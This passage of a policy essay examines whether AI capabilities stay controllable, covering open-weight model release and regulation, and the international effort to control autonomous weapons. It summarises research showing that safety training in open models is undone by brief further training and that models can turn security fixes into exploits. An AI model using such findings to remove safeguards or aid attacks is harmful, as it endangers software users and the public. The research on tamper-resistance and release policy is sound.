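The best open models are now so large that few people can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the memory of the graphics chips, and a good gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. Holding Kimi K3 takes at least 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which means three servers of the usual size. If a rented H100 costs $2 to $3 an hour, the three servers cost roughly $50 to $70 an hour. A criminal gang could easily afford this, but a teenager could not. A user can also run such a model from an ordinary server's main memory, but far more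 slowly.

Most people who want to use the largest open models will therefore go to a hosting company such as Fireworks or Together, both of which Epoch AI used for some of its tests. A host can screen requests and close accounts much as a closed developer can. This makes hosts a chokepoint, which is missing from intuition (B).

Hosting companies are a fairly weak point of control, because customers can switch hosts as easily as they can switch undressing sites, and some hosts are in China. Price is not a barrier either. At the companies' list prices, one long run of the simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while it estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models. Regulators would have to get nearly all hosts to act at once, and would still miss anyone who rents chips and installs the model themselves.

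The chokepoint is also temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Together, the estimates give a rough timetable for a new ability:

| Stage | Delay after the best closed model | Who can still refuse a user |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | None | The developer |
| Open model that needs a server | 2 to 6 months in general, 4 to 7 for hacking | Hosting companies, unless the user rents chips directly |
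| Open model for a gaming card | Up to about a year | Nobody |

### Who can publish a leading model

Probably fewer than 20 companies have recently published leading open models. In the comparisons by Raschka and Epoch AI, the leading models of the past year and a half come mainly from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and from OpenAI, Google and Amazon in the United States. Other publishers include France's Mistral.

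These companies do not publish all their models. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024, only 71 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Alibaba has published many models but kept Qwen3-Max, one of its largest, on its own servers. A rule requiring permission to publish would interfere with a decision a few boards already make, and the authorities would easily notice a violation, since publishing a model means announcing it.

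Open-weight models are hard for Western governments to regulate because the best ones are Chinese, and no Western government can forbid a Chinese company to publish the weights. American officials have tried to limit what those companies can build. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused the company of distillation, saying it had trained K3 on answers from Fable, an Anthropic model.

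The Decoder suggests that safeguards on a closed model also limit the open models that copy it. K3 scored well on general tests but poorly on hacking, reaching step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while American frontier models reached 28.5. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would have contained little about hacking for K3 to learn from. This is only a hypothesis, and any benefit seems to have been brief, because Kimi K3.1 Pro became good at hacking within months.

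### Safeguards meant to last

Governments could let developers publish a model's weights only if its safeguards survive tampering. Researchers have tried to build such safeguards mainly by training the finished model to resist alteration and by keeping dangerous material out of its training data.

#### Training against tampering

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attacks on a model's safeguards during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. One of the best-known methods is TAR. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a paper on an alternative approach, excluded TAR from its comparisons because it was expensive and delicate. Two later evaluations of TAR had also found that it struggled to resist further training and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

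Other methods have done little better. Attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques with several hundred steps or fewer of further training, a tiny amount compared with the original training. Each step is a small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text.

#### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learned dangerous knowledge is harder to corrupt than one trained to withhold it. They focused on biology that could help someone make a weapon, and measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test, a harmless proxy for the dangerous knowledge.

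Their filter worked in two stages. A program flagged every document that contained at least two listed terms, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A small language model that they had trained on expert-labelled examples could then sort the flagged documents into hazardous and harmless ones. Running the filter took less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for training. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), some with the filter and some without. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document.

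The filtered models knew much less about hazardous biology and did just as well on other subjects. The team then trained them further on hazardous text to test how quickly the knowledge came back. The models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much further training as models protected by the best methods applied after training could withstand.

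This is the strongest result so far for a lasting safeguard, but it has large caveats. The 300 million tokens were only about one part in 1,800 of the original training text, so a determined attacker could use many more. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion weights, about 1/400 as many as Kimi K3, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half the questions on the biology test correctly, where guessing would get a quarter. A larger model might work out the missing facts from the remaining text. The filtered models could still use hazardous material when it appeared in a document given to them, and none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks.

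Other results are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that one team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Overall, they think filtering works best when a whole field of science can be removed, and works poorly on attitudes such as a willingness to refuse. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge.

#### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot's engineers noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro became steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company attributes this to security material in the model's general training data and security tasks among its practice exercises. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

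It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test was to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each. The uncut version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released model 81 per cent, and Kimi K3 33.3 per cent. The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, but they removed only about a sixth of the roughly 57 points that the extra training would otherwise have added to K3's score.

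One reason is probably that a programmer who understands code well enough to repair it has most of the skill needed to attack it. Moonshot ran the test itself, but AISI's result supports the finding, since the released model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot did not report whether further training restores the removed skill, the question O'Brien and colleagues asked about biology.

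Still, the risk depends on what else an attacker could download. Moonshot reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7 per cent of the same tasks. The uncut Kimi would therefore have raised the best publicly available score by about 5 points, while the cut version did not raise it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. A developer that follows this principle adds little risk by itself, but it does not reduce the risk from models that are already public.

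#### Tests before release

Until safeguards can survive changes to a model, careful testing before release may be the most useful thing a rule can require. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that current safeguards typically fail when people alter a model, and concludes that developers should assess the versions others could make from it as well as the one they publish. That means giving auditors full access to the weights and measuring the worst that an altered version could do. If the results are alarming, the developer can still keep the weights private.

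Casper and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer first offers the model only through its own service and watches how people use it. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a release of this kind, in which Moonshot AI offered the model to customers in late October and promised the weights by 4 November. That is under two weeks, too short for much outside testing. Testers did measure Kimi K3's hacking skill before its weights came out and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but nobody had the power to delay the release because of that.

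### Law on releasing weights

#### The European Union

The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the documentation duties if they publish the weights under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. A restrictive licence like Kimi K3's may not qualify.

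The exemption normally ends at 10^25 training operations, the threshold at which the Act's duties on "systemic" risk begin for open and closed models alike. Most leading open models have probably stayed below it. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3.2, 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b and 6 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. K3 has nearly three times as many weights as K2.5. If its training operations grew in proportion, K3 took about 1.6 × 10^25 and is above the threshold, but that is a guess.

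Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5 that would be about 2 × 10^24 operations, whereas removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The most dangerous alterations therefore fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, although the ban on undressing systems can still cover someone who turns an open model into one.

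The remedies are also weak. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but an open-weight developer can only take down its own page, not the copies others have downloaded. The Commission can also fine developers, but fines are less of a threat to a Chinese company with few European customers. The duties that matter for open models are therefore the ones developers must meet before publication.

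#### The United States

No federal law restricts the publication of weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American companies to publish open models, partly so that the world does not come to rely on Chinese ones. The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of frontier models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the framework covers certain closed models and, so far, no open ones. This is an odd priority, since a company can still correct a closed model after release. The California and New York laws apply to both open and closed models, but only those trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is far above any of the estimates for open models.

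#### China

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public inside the country. Companies must keep forbidden content out of those services, and many must pass a security assessment. Because the rules apply to services, they do little about model weights that Moonshot uploads for foreigners to download. National policy has favoured openness, and a State Council plan of August 2025 calls for supporting open-source AI. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* advertised Kimi K3 before its weights were out. If the Chinese government decided that open models threatened its security, it could probably stop their release faster than any Western government could, because the companies, their staff and their data centres are within its reach.

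### The dispute over restriction

The argument for restricting publication starts from the fact that published weights cannot be recalled. Closed developers have warned since 2025 that their models are approaching dangerous levels of skill in biology and hacking, and they rely on filters and account checks so that they can keep selling those models. Open models reach the same level some months later without those protections. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

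Hacking provides more immediate evidence. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's newer open model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can see a fix for open-source software as soon as programmers write it, so attackers can now exploit the flaw before users receive the fix. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week, faster than hospitals can adapt.

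Opponents of restriction reply that defenders use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach in 2026, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. A hospital can also use an open model to analyse records without sending them to a foreign company, adapt it to its own needs, and rely on a version that no supplier can change or withdraw. Some safety research requires the weights. These arguments concern whether restriction is desirable, and AISI accepts most of them despite its worries about open models.

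#### The open-weight paradox

Gomes argues that restricting open weights without providing an alternative would reduce what regulators can see, even if the policy were meant to improve safety. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and only 39 host any of the large public cloud companies' data centres. People who need AI would therefore turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers beyond Western law, and activity that can now be audited would move to places where nobody can audit it.

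His evidence is mostly about other restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 heads of cybersecurity, 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both examples show that people evade bans on things they want, but a release rule isn't aimed at office workers who paste reports into forbidden chatbots.

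A more direct reply is that open weights make it possible to run a model on a private machine, where use is already about as hidden as it can be. If a company never publishes a dangerous model, users can't move to a hidden copy unless someone steals it. They can only move to weaker open models or to closed ones, whose providers keep records. The paradox is therefore convincing for models that are already public, where a ban would mostly drive honest users away, but much weaker for models still on their developers' servers.

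A restriction on publishing open-weight models has little effect at first if only one country imposes it, because people can download another country's models. On Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best open model was Chinese, so the public would still have had it if American companies had published none. If Chinese companies had published none instead, the best open model would have been Amazon's, which was 84 days further behind the frontier. The difference would grow if either country's companies stopped publishing for years.

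Gomes would prefer to put the controls into the chips, so that hardware could prove what people run on it while weights circulate freely. He would start with logging of large training runs and regular check-ins by the hardware. Replacing existing chips would take years, and the controls would have to cover gaming cards as well as data-centre chips before they could affect someone running a model at home. His more practical suggestion is to pair any restriction with a governed alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, which should keep more honest users where their activity is visible.

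### Does publication end control?

Intuition (B), that public weights make a capability uncontrollable, is right about the copies that are already out. Nothing regulators have tried has recalled them, and the safeguards developers train into a finished model do not last once the weights are public. For the largest models, though, hosting companies keep some control for perhaps six months to a year, until an equally capable model can run on a gaming graphics card.

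Contrary to the intuition, publication is not a fact about the technology but a decision that fewer than 20 companies make, each at a known moment. Moonshot made its cuts at that stage, and a regulator could require cuts then too. The prediction "hardly controllable after release" therefore seems right, and the matching prediction before release would be "partly controllable". The companies are easy to find and their conduct is easy to check, but most of the best ones answer to a government that wants them to publish.

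Control before release also has a weakness that the other chokepoints lack. When Visa puts pressure on one bank, it removes that bank's share of the trade, but a release rule that binds nine developers out of ten may remove almost nothing, because the tenth can supply everyone. This matters most for harms that need a fixed level of ability, such as helping someone with a pathogen. For hacking, where the lag gives defenders time, even a rule that delays each release by a few months could help if it covers the leading developer. AISI and CAISI already have the staff to test models during such a delay, but they would need the legal power to impose one and an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which neither government has proposed.

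## Autonomous weapons

A government can order a company to keep a dangerous model private, but an army answers to the same government that would have to agree to any rule on weapons. According to Intuition (E), states' weapons should still be easier to control than apps anyone can download. The six properties led to the opposite prediction, that autonomous weapons would be "hardly controllable", and more than ten years of United Nations talks have not produced a binding rule.

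### From homing missile to hunting drone

Under a UN definition cited by Jurist, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* contrasts it with a remotely piloted drone, whose operator decides when to attack. A crew can give an autonomous drone an area and a description of its targets, then leave it to find them.

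Machines have done parts of this job for decades, and weapons differ in how much of the choice they leave to a person.

| Weapon | Who picks the particular target | What the machine does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking missile | The pilot, before launch | Follows that target |
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot, over a video link | Keeps itself stable |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot, who marks the target on a screen | Flies the last stretch, even if the link fails |
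| Ship's gun against incoming missiles, in automatic mode | The machine, while a sailor watches and can stop it | Detects, chooses and fires |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars | The machine | Circles until it picks up a radar signal, then dives at the source |
| Drone that recognises vehicles or people | The machine | Searches an area with a camera, chooses and attacks |

The ship's gun, the Harpy and the drone that recognises vehicles or people all meet the definition. The Harpy has been in service since the 1990s and does not need modern AI, because the air-defence radars it targets give off a distinctive signal. A drone with a camera has a much harder task, because it must tell a soldier from a farmer, and a soldier who is fighting from one who is trying to surrender.

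Terminal guidance is the hardest feature to write rules for. A drone that has it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person chooses the target. But the drone already carries a camera, a computer and software that can follow a shape on the ground. It would become an autonomous weapon, with no change in appearance, if its makers added a program that suggests targets and a setting that accepts those suggestions without human approval.

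### Watts's six criteria

General principles in the law of war already cover every weapon. One forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. A 1977 treaty also obliges its members to check each new weapon against the law before adopting it. Watts (2015) traced the history of the general principles in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*. He found that nearly all states accept the principles but disagree about what they mean, so the principles have done little to keep new weapons out of use. His finding weakens Russia's argument that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons.

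Rules about particular weapons have a more mixed record, and Watts looked for qualities of the weapons that might explain it. The second column of the table follows Scharre and Lamberth's summary of his six criteria in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). The third column applies the criteria to the situation in late 2026 and is not Watts's assessment.

| Criterion | What history suggests | Autonomous weapons now |
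|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States keep weapons that give them unprecedented access to enemy targets | Resist control, because they can work when jamming cuts off the pilot |
| Novelty | Mixed record | Points neither way |
| Deployment | Weapons that armies already rely on resist control | Limited use so far, but growing |
| Medical compatibility | Weapons resist control if field hospitals can treat the wounds | Resist control, because they cause the same wounds as other explosives |
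| Disruptiveness | Powerful states try to restrain weapons that threaten their position, but rarely succeed | Powerful states are developing them |
| Notoriety | Public campaigns can make control likelier | Favour control, because the UN secretary-general, the Pope and the Red Cross all want binding rules |

Notoriety is the only property of autonomous weapons that clearly favours control. The medical criterion helps explain why the campaign against them has a harder task than earlier campaigns. Opponents of blinding lasers could point to the injury itself, but an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one. The objection to autonomous weapons is that no human decided to kill the victim. Photographs cannot show this, though it may be the more serious objection.

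In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his model to these weapons and found that some of their qualities favored regulation and others worked against it. He concluded that states were unlikely to accept a ban or a widely ratified rule in the near future, mainly because they were uncertain how effective the weapons would be. His forecast was right, but that reason has since weakened. In 2016 a state might have refused a ban because it did not know what it would be giving up. The war in Ukraine has shown armies what the technology can do, which gives them a stronger reason to refuse.

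### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth regroup such criteria by whether they make a rule desirable to states or feasible. States find a rule desirable if the weapon's perceived horror outweighs its military value, and if they want to deny it to their enemies more than they want it for themselves. A rule is feasible if it is clear, armies can obey it, states can check each other's compliance, and only a few states need to agree.

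How well a weapon can be controlled depends most on its military value. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare nuclear with chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but states keep them because nothing else has the same political effect, while most states have given up chemical weapons. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has also held so far, and few armies have much use for those lasers.

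The failures are more informative for autonomous weapons, because some of the rules required things that armed forces could not do in practice. Before the First World War, the law required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew on board before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. The ban on gas that states agreed before the war covered only projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without breaking the letter of the rule. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities. That restraint ended after German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin in reply.

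Most of these cases involve retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A rule that an army can break by accident is therefore fragile.

In 2023 Lamberth and Scharre counted the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions among the successes, partly because the bans are absolute. That verdict now looks too favourable. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had found the mine ban desirable while the danger was distant, but in 2025 they all gave notice that they would leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

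Autonomous weapons do poorly on all four tests of feasibility:

- Clarity: states do not agree on what they would be banning. In 2022 China proposed to treat as unacceptable weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop after launch and that learn to behave in ways people did not expect. Hardly any existing weapon fits that description.
- Obedience: a drone may lose contact with its pilot in the middle of an attack, and a rule that requires a pilot would then require it to give up.
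- Checking: one state cannot easily see whether another's drones have a pilot.
- Numbers: the Cold War treaties on missiles often needed only Washington and Moscow to agree, but dozens of countries can build a small drone.

The comparison with nuclear weapons behind intuition (E) fails mainly on the last two, because a drone needs nothing as scarce as enriched uranium.

### What Ukraine has shown

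Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* reports that both sides in Ukraine have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. Many ordinary attack drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers through a live video link. Jamming breaks the link, often in the last few hundred metres, and the drone crashes or misses. Terminal guidance lets the pilot lock on to the target before the link breaks.

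Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Outsiders cannot easily check battlefield figures like these, but even a much smaller gain would matter. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Auterion, a company with American and German offices, would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or about $1,500 a kit.

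These numbers give a rough idea of why armies want the technology. The cost of one hit is the cost of a drone divided by its chance of hitting:

cost per hit = (drone + guidance kit) ÷ hit rate

Suppose a simple drone costs $500. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, one hit costs about $3,300. With a $1,500 kit that raises the rate to 75 per cent, a hit costs about $2,700. But if the kit only raises the rate from 20 to 70 per cent, a hit costs $2,500 without it and nearly $2,900 with it. A simpler $200 module that worked as well would bring the cost down to about $1,000 even in this less favourable case. These figures leave out the value of reaching a target that no piloted drone could reach through the jamming.

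The numbers were still small in 2025. Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-guided drones among the nearly two million that Ukraine acquired in 2024, or about 0.5 per cent. The 33,000 kits would be under 2 per cent of that total. In nearly all of these, a pilot still chose the target. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported in November that, according to activists, drones that can strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely. Lamberth and Scharre think it may be easier to ban a weapon before armies rely on it for their defence. That period is not quite over, but it will not last long if the guidance keeps getting cheaper.

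The components of autonomous weapons are hard to restrict. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searches for targets by itself. Its computer was a Chinese product built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small module sold for robots and smart cameras, although Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia in 2022. American chip controls mainly target data centres, and a module that costs a few hundred dollars and fits in a pocket is much easier to smuggle than a rack of servers. Training the software is not an obstacle either, because a single gaming card and some footage are enough to teach a program to recognise a tank, and the Russian and Ukrainian armies both have plenty of footage.

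### Why inspection is hard

A treaty inspector can count drones and examine their warheads, but cannot tell from this whether the drones will wait for a pilot's approval before attacking. That may depend on one line in a settings file, which the army can change with a software update after the inspector leaves. Military drones are already hard to tell from civilian ones, and military drones that need a pilot's approval also look the same as those that don't.

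Reading the software would settle the question for one drone on one day. But it would also reveal which shapes the drone looks for, at what range it recognises them and how it reacts to decoys. An enemy who learned this could paint its vehicles to avoid recognition. Lamberth and Scharre quote Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on this trade-off, which affects most arms control: an inspection open enough to reassure the other side may also expose weaknesses that it could exploit. Inspectors could count missile silos without learning how to defeat the missiles inside. An army can safely show less of a drone, because much of the drone's effectiveness comes from its software.

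Lamberth and Scharre list three possible ways of checking AI weapons: intrusive inspection, restrictions on computing hardware, and regulation of features visible from outside, such as size, weight or payload. Restricting hardware is unpromising for chips as small and common as the Jetson. Under the third approach, a state could agree not to build armed drones below a certain weight. Other states could check this by weighing the drones, but the rule would also forbid the cheap piloted drones that both armies in Ukraine depend on.

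#### Logs

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that weapon systems record, for every attack, what the operator saw and when the operator gave the order. The army would keep the recording secret and send the treaty body only a hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. If a strike later looked suspicious, the treaty body could ask for that recording, recompute the hash and check that it matched the one the army had sent.

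The treaty body would not need to see many recordings. If one strike in 100 had no human approval and inspectors checked 300 strikes at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. However, the hash proves only that nobody has changed the recording since the army filed it. An army could file a false recording, with an invented order from an invented operator. It could also leave out some strikes, though an enemy who had collected the wreckage could expose the omission.

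Even a genuine recording might show an operator approving 80 targets in an hour after a two-second look at each, which a campaigner would hardly call human control. A treaty would have to specify how much attention is enough, but no log can measure attention directly.

#### Radio links

A piloted drone usually sends out video and receives commands, so an enemy with the right receivers can record its signals. If a drone chased a moving lorry without sending or receiving any signals, software was probably steering it. Armies already record these signals to jam them, so this check takes little extra effort.

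This check has become less reliable since 2024, when Russian and then Ukrainian units began flying large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre. The pilot has full control through the fibre and the drone sends out no radio signal, so an enemy's receivers cannot distinguish it from an autonomous one. A jammed drone with terminal guidance also stops transmitting before it hits, although a person chose the target. Even good evidence belongs to one side in a war, and the other side will say it is invented.

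The checks can sometimes support an accusation, but they cannot give a state much confidence that its rival is keeping a promise. That matters because states mostly obey such rules out of fear of retaliation, and a state cannot retaliate against violations it does not notice.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. An expert group on autonomous weapons finished three years of work in early September 2026 with a report that had become "significantly watered down", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The next chance for a decision was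 the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to start negotiations on a binding protocol. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) put the number in favour at around 100. The coalition's count includes states that were only open to negotiating, so fewer may be firmly committed to a treaty.

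Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, describes a week-long meeting that went wrong from the start. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The delegates got around Russia's veto on formal negotiations by meeting informally.

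Løvold (2026) tracks the wording through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his tone is partisan, but his account of the successive drafts is specific.

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
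| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate "an instrument", by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The delegates agreed on the final version an hour later. The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterward whether it should be binding. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

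Reports differ on who opposed binding rules. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) and Reuters name the United States, Russia and Israel. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) names only the United States and Russia, as examples of countries that have the technology. Stanciuc relays a longer list from Politico, in which two EU diplomats said that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so there is no vote to settle the matter. The shorter lists probably name the governments that objected openly, and the longer one adds those that were content to let others object.

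The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross were disappointed. The ambassador, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the next stage should work out which weapons the law already forbids and which it allows but could regulate.

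One argument for the result is Lamberth and Scharre's finding that the legal status of an agreement has had little effect on whether states keep it. Armies broke binding treaties on gas, while an informal arrangement has had some success in limiting missile exports. By that reasoning, optional guidelines that the United States and Russia meant to follow would be worth more than a treaty neither had signed. But the delegates also removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions", and without them the guidelines seem to contain little for either government to follow.

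States that want a treaty could leave the CCW and write one without the objectors, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, has already passed several resolutions on the subject. Such a treaty would mostly bind countries that were not planning to build the weapons, but it might still influence the others. The United States never joined the mine ban but largely stopped using anti-personnel mines for decades, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

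### When a supplier refuses

Without a treaty, each state sets its own limits. The best-known example is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use, though a deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon decides what "appropriate" means and can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. In October 2026 it set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

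A company that supplies the Pentagon might be able to impose a stricter limit by refusing to sell. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon used on classified networks, tested this in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a hostile state might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

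The refusal failed as a chokepoint almost immediately. The customer found another supplier of similar models within hours, so displacement in the formula for reduction in use was close to 1. Anthropic went to court over the designation, but even a complete victory would not stop a competitor from selling. The refusal may have had some effect on the terms. OpenAI said that its agreement also protected human responsibility for the use of force. But the published wording barred the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the limit depends largely on a directive that the Pentagon can change.

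The share of the capability passing through these companies is also small. A drone that locks on to a lorry needs a program that recognises lorries and runs on a small chip, not a language model in a data centre. Language models matter more for planning attacks and sifting intelligence, where a person may still give the order.

Earlier refusals ended similarly. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, after staff protests, and other companies took over the work. In April 2022 the Chinese firm DJI, the largest maker of small civilian drones, suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine, but resellers in other countries kept both armies supplied. DJI had a far larger market share than Anthropic, which suggests that the refusals failed more because the customers were states than because the suppliers' market shares were too small. Unlike an unlicensed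 pharmacy, a state has a large budget and can punish a supplier that drops it.

China as a whole is a stronger candidate, because most small drone motors, batteries and cameras come from Chinese factories. It began to restrict exports of some drone parts in 2023, but both armies have continued to build drones in very large numbers. Even a complete halt to exports would affect piloted and autonomous drones alike, since they use the same motors.

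### Rules on use instead of a ban

Many governments doubt that a ban could work but think that rules on how armies use the weapons might. Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and regulating the rest. The rules would limit the kinds of target, the area and the time, and require a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

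There are good reasons to expect some of this to hold. Armies already want much of it, because a drone that chooses targets too freely may attack their own troops. States would also lose less by agreeing, since they could keep the research, the chips and the drones. A limit on use also matches how states have handled other technologies. The blinding laser protocol, for example, forbids lasers "specifically designed" to blind people but does not limit how powerful a laser may be, and armies can still use lasers to measure distance.

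The main counterargument is that, in Lamberth and Scharre's history, states at war have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The submarine and bombing rules, which both restricted use, collapsed within months or a few years. A requirement for constant human supervision looks uncomfortably like the requirement for submarines to surface. An army would have to keep a radio link open while the enemy is jamming it, so obeying would mean losing the drone and the target. As with the stray bombers of 1940, if a drone mistook an ambulance for an army lorry, the other side could not tell whether it was an error or a decision to stop obeying the rule.

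The reply is strongest against supervision and weaker against the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people, which is complete but narrow. An army could obey the ban under jamming, because a drone that had lost contact with its pilot could still attack a tank. The ban would also be simple to explain to soldiers. The obstacle is again desirability, since infantry are among the main targets of small drones in Ukraine and neither side would want to be the first to stop targeting them. Violations would be hard to prove too, because investigators could not tell from a body whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

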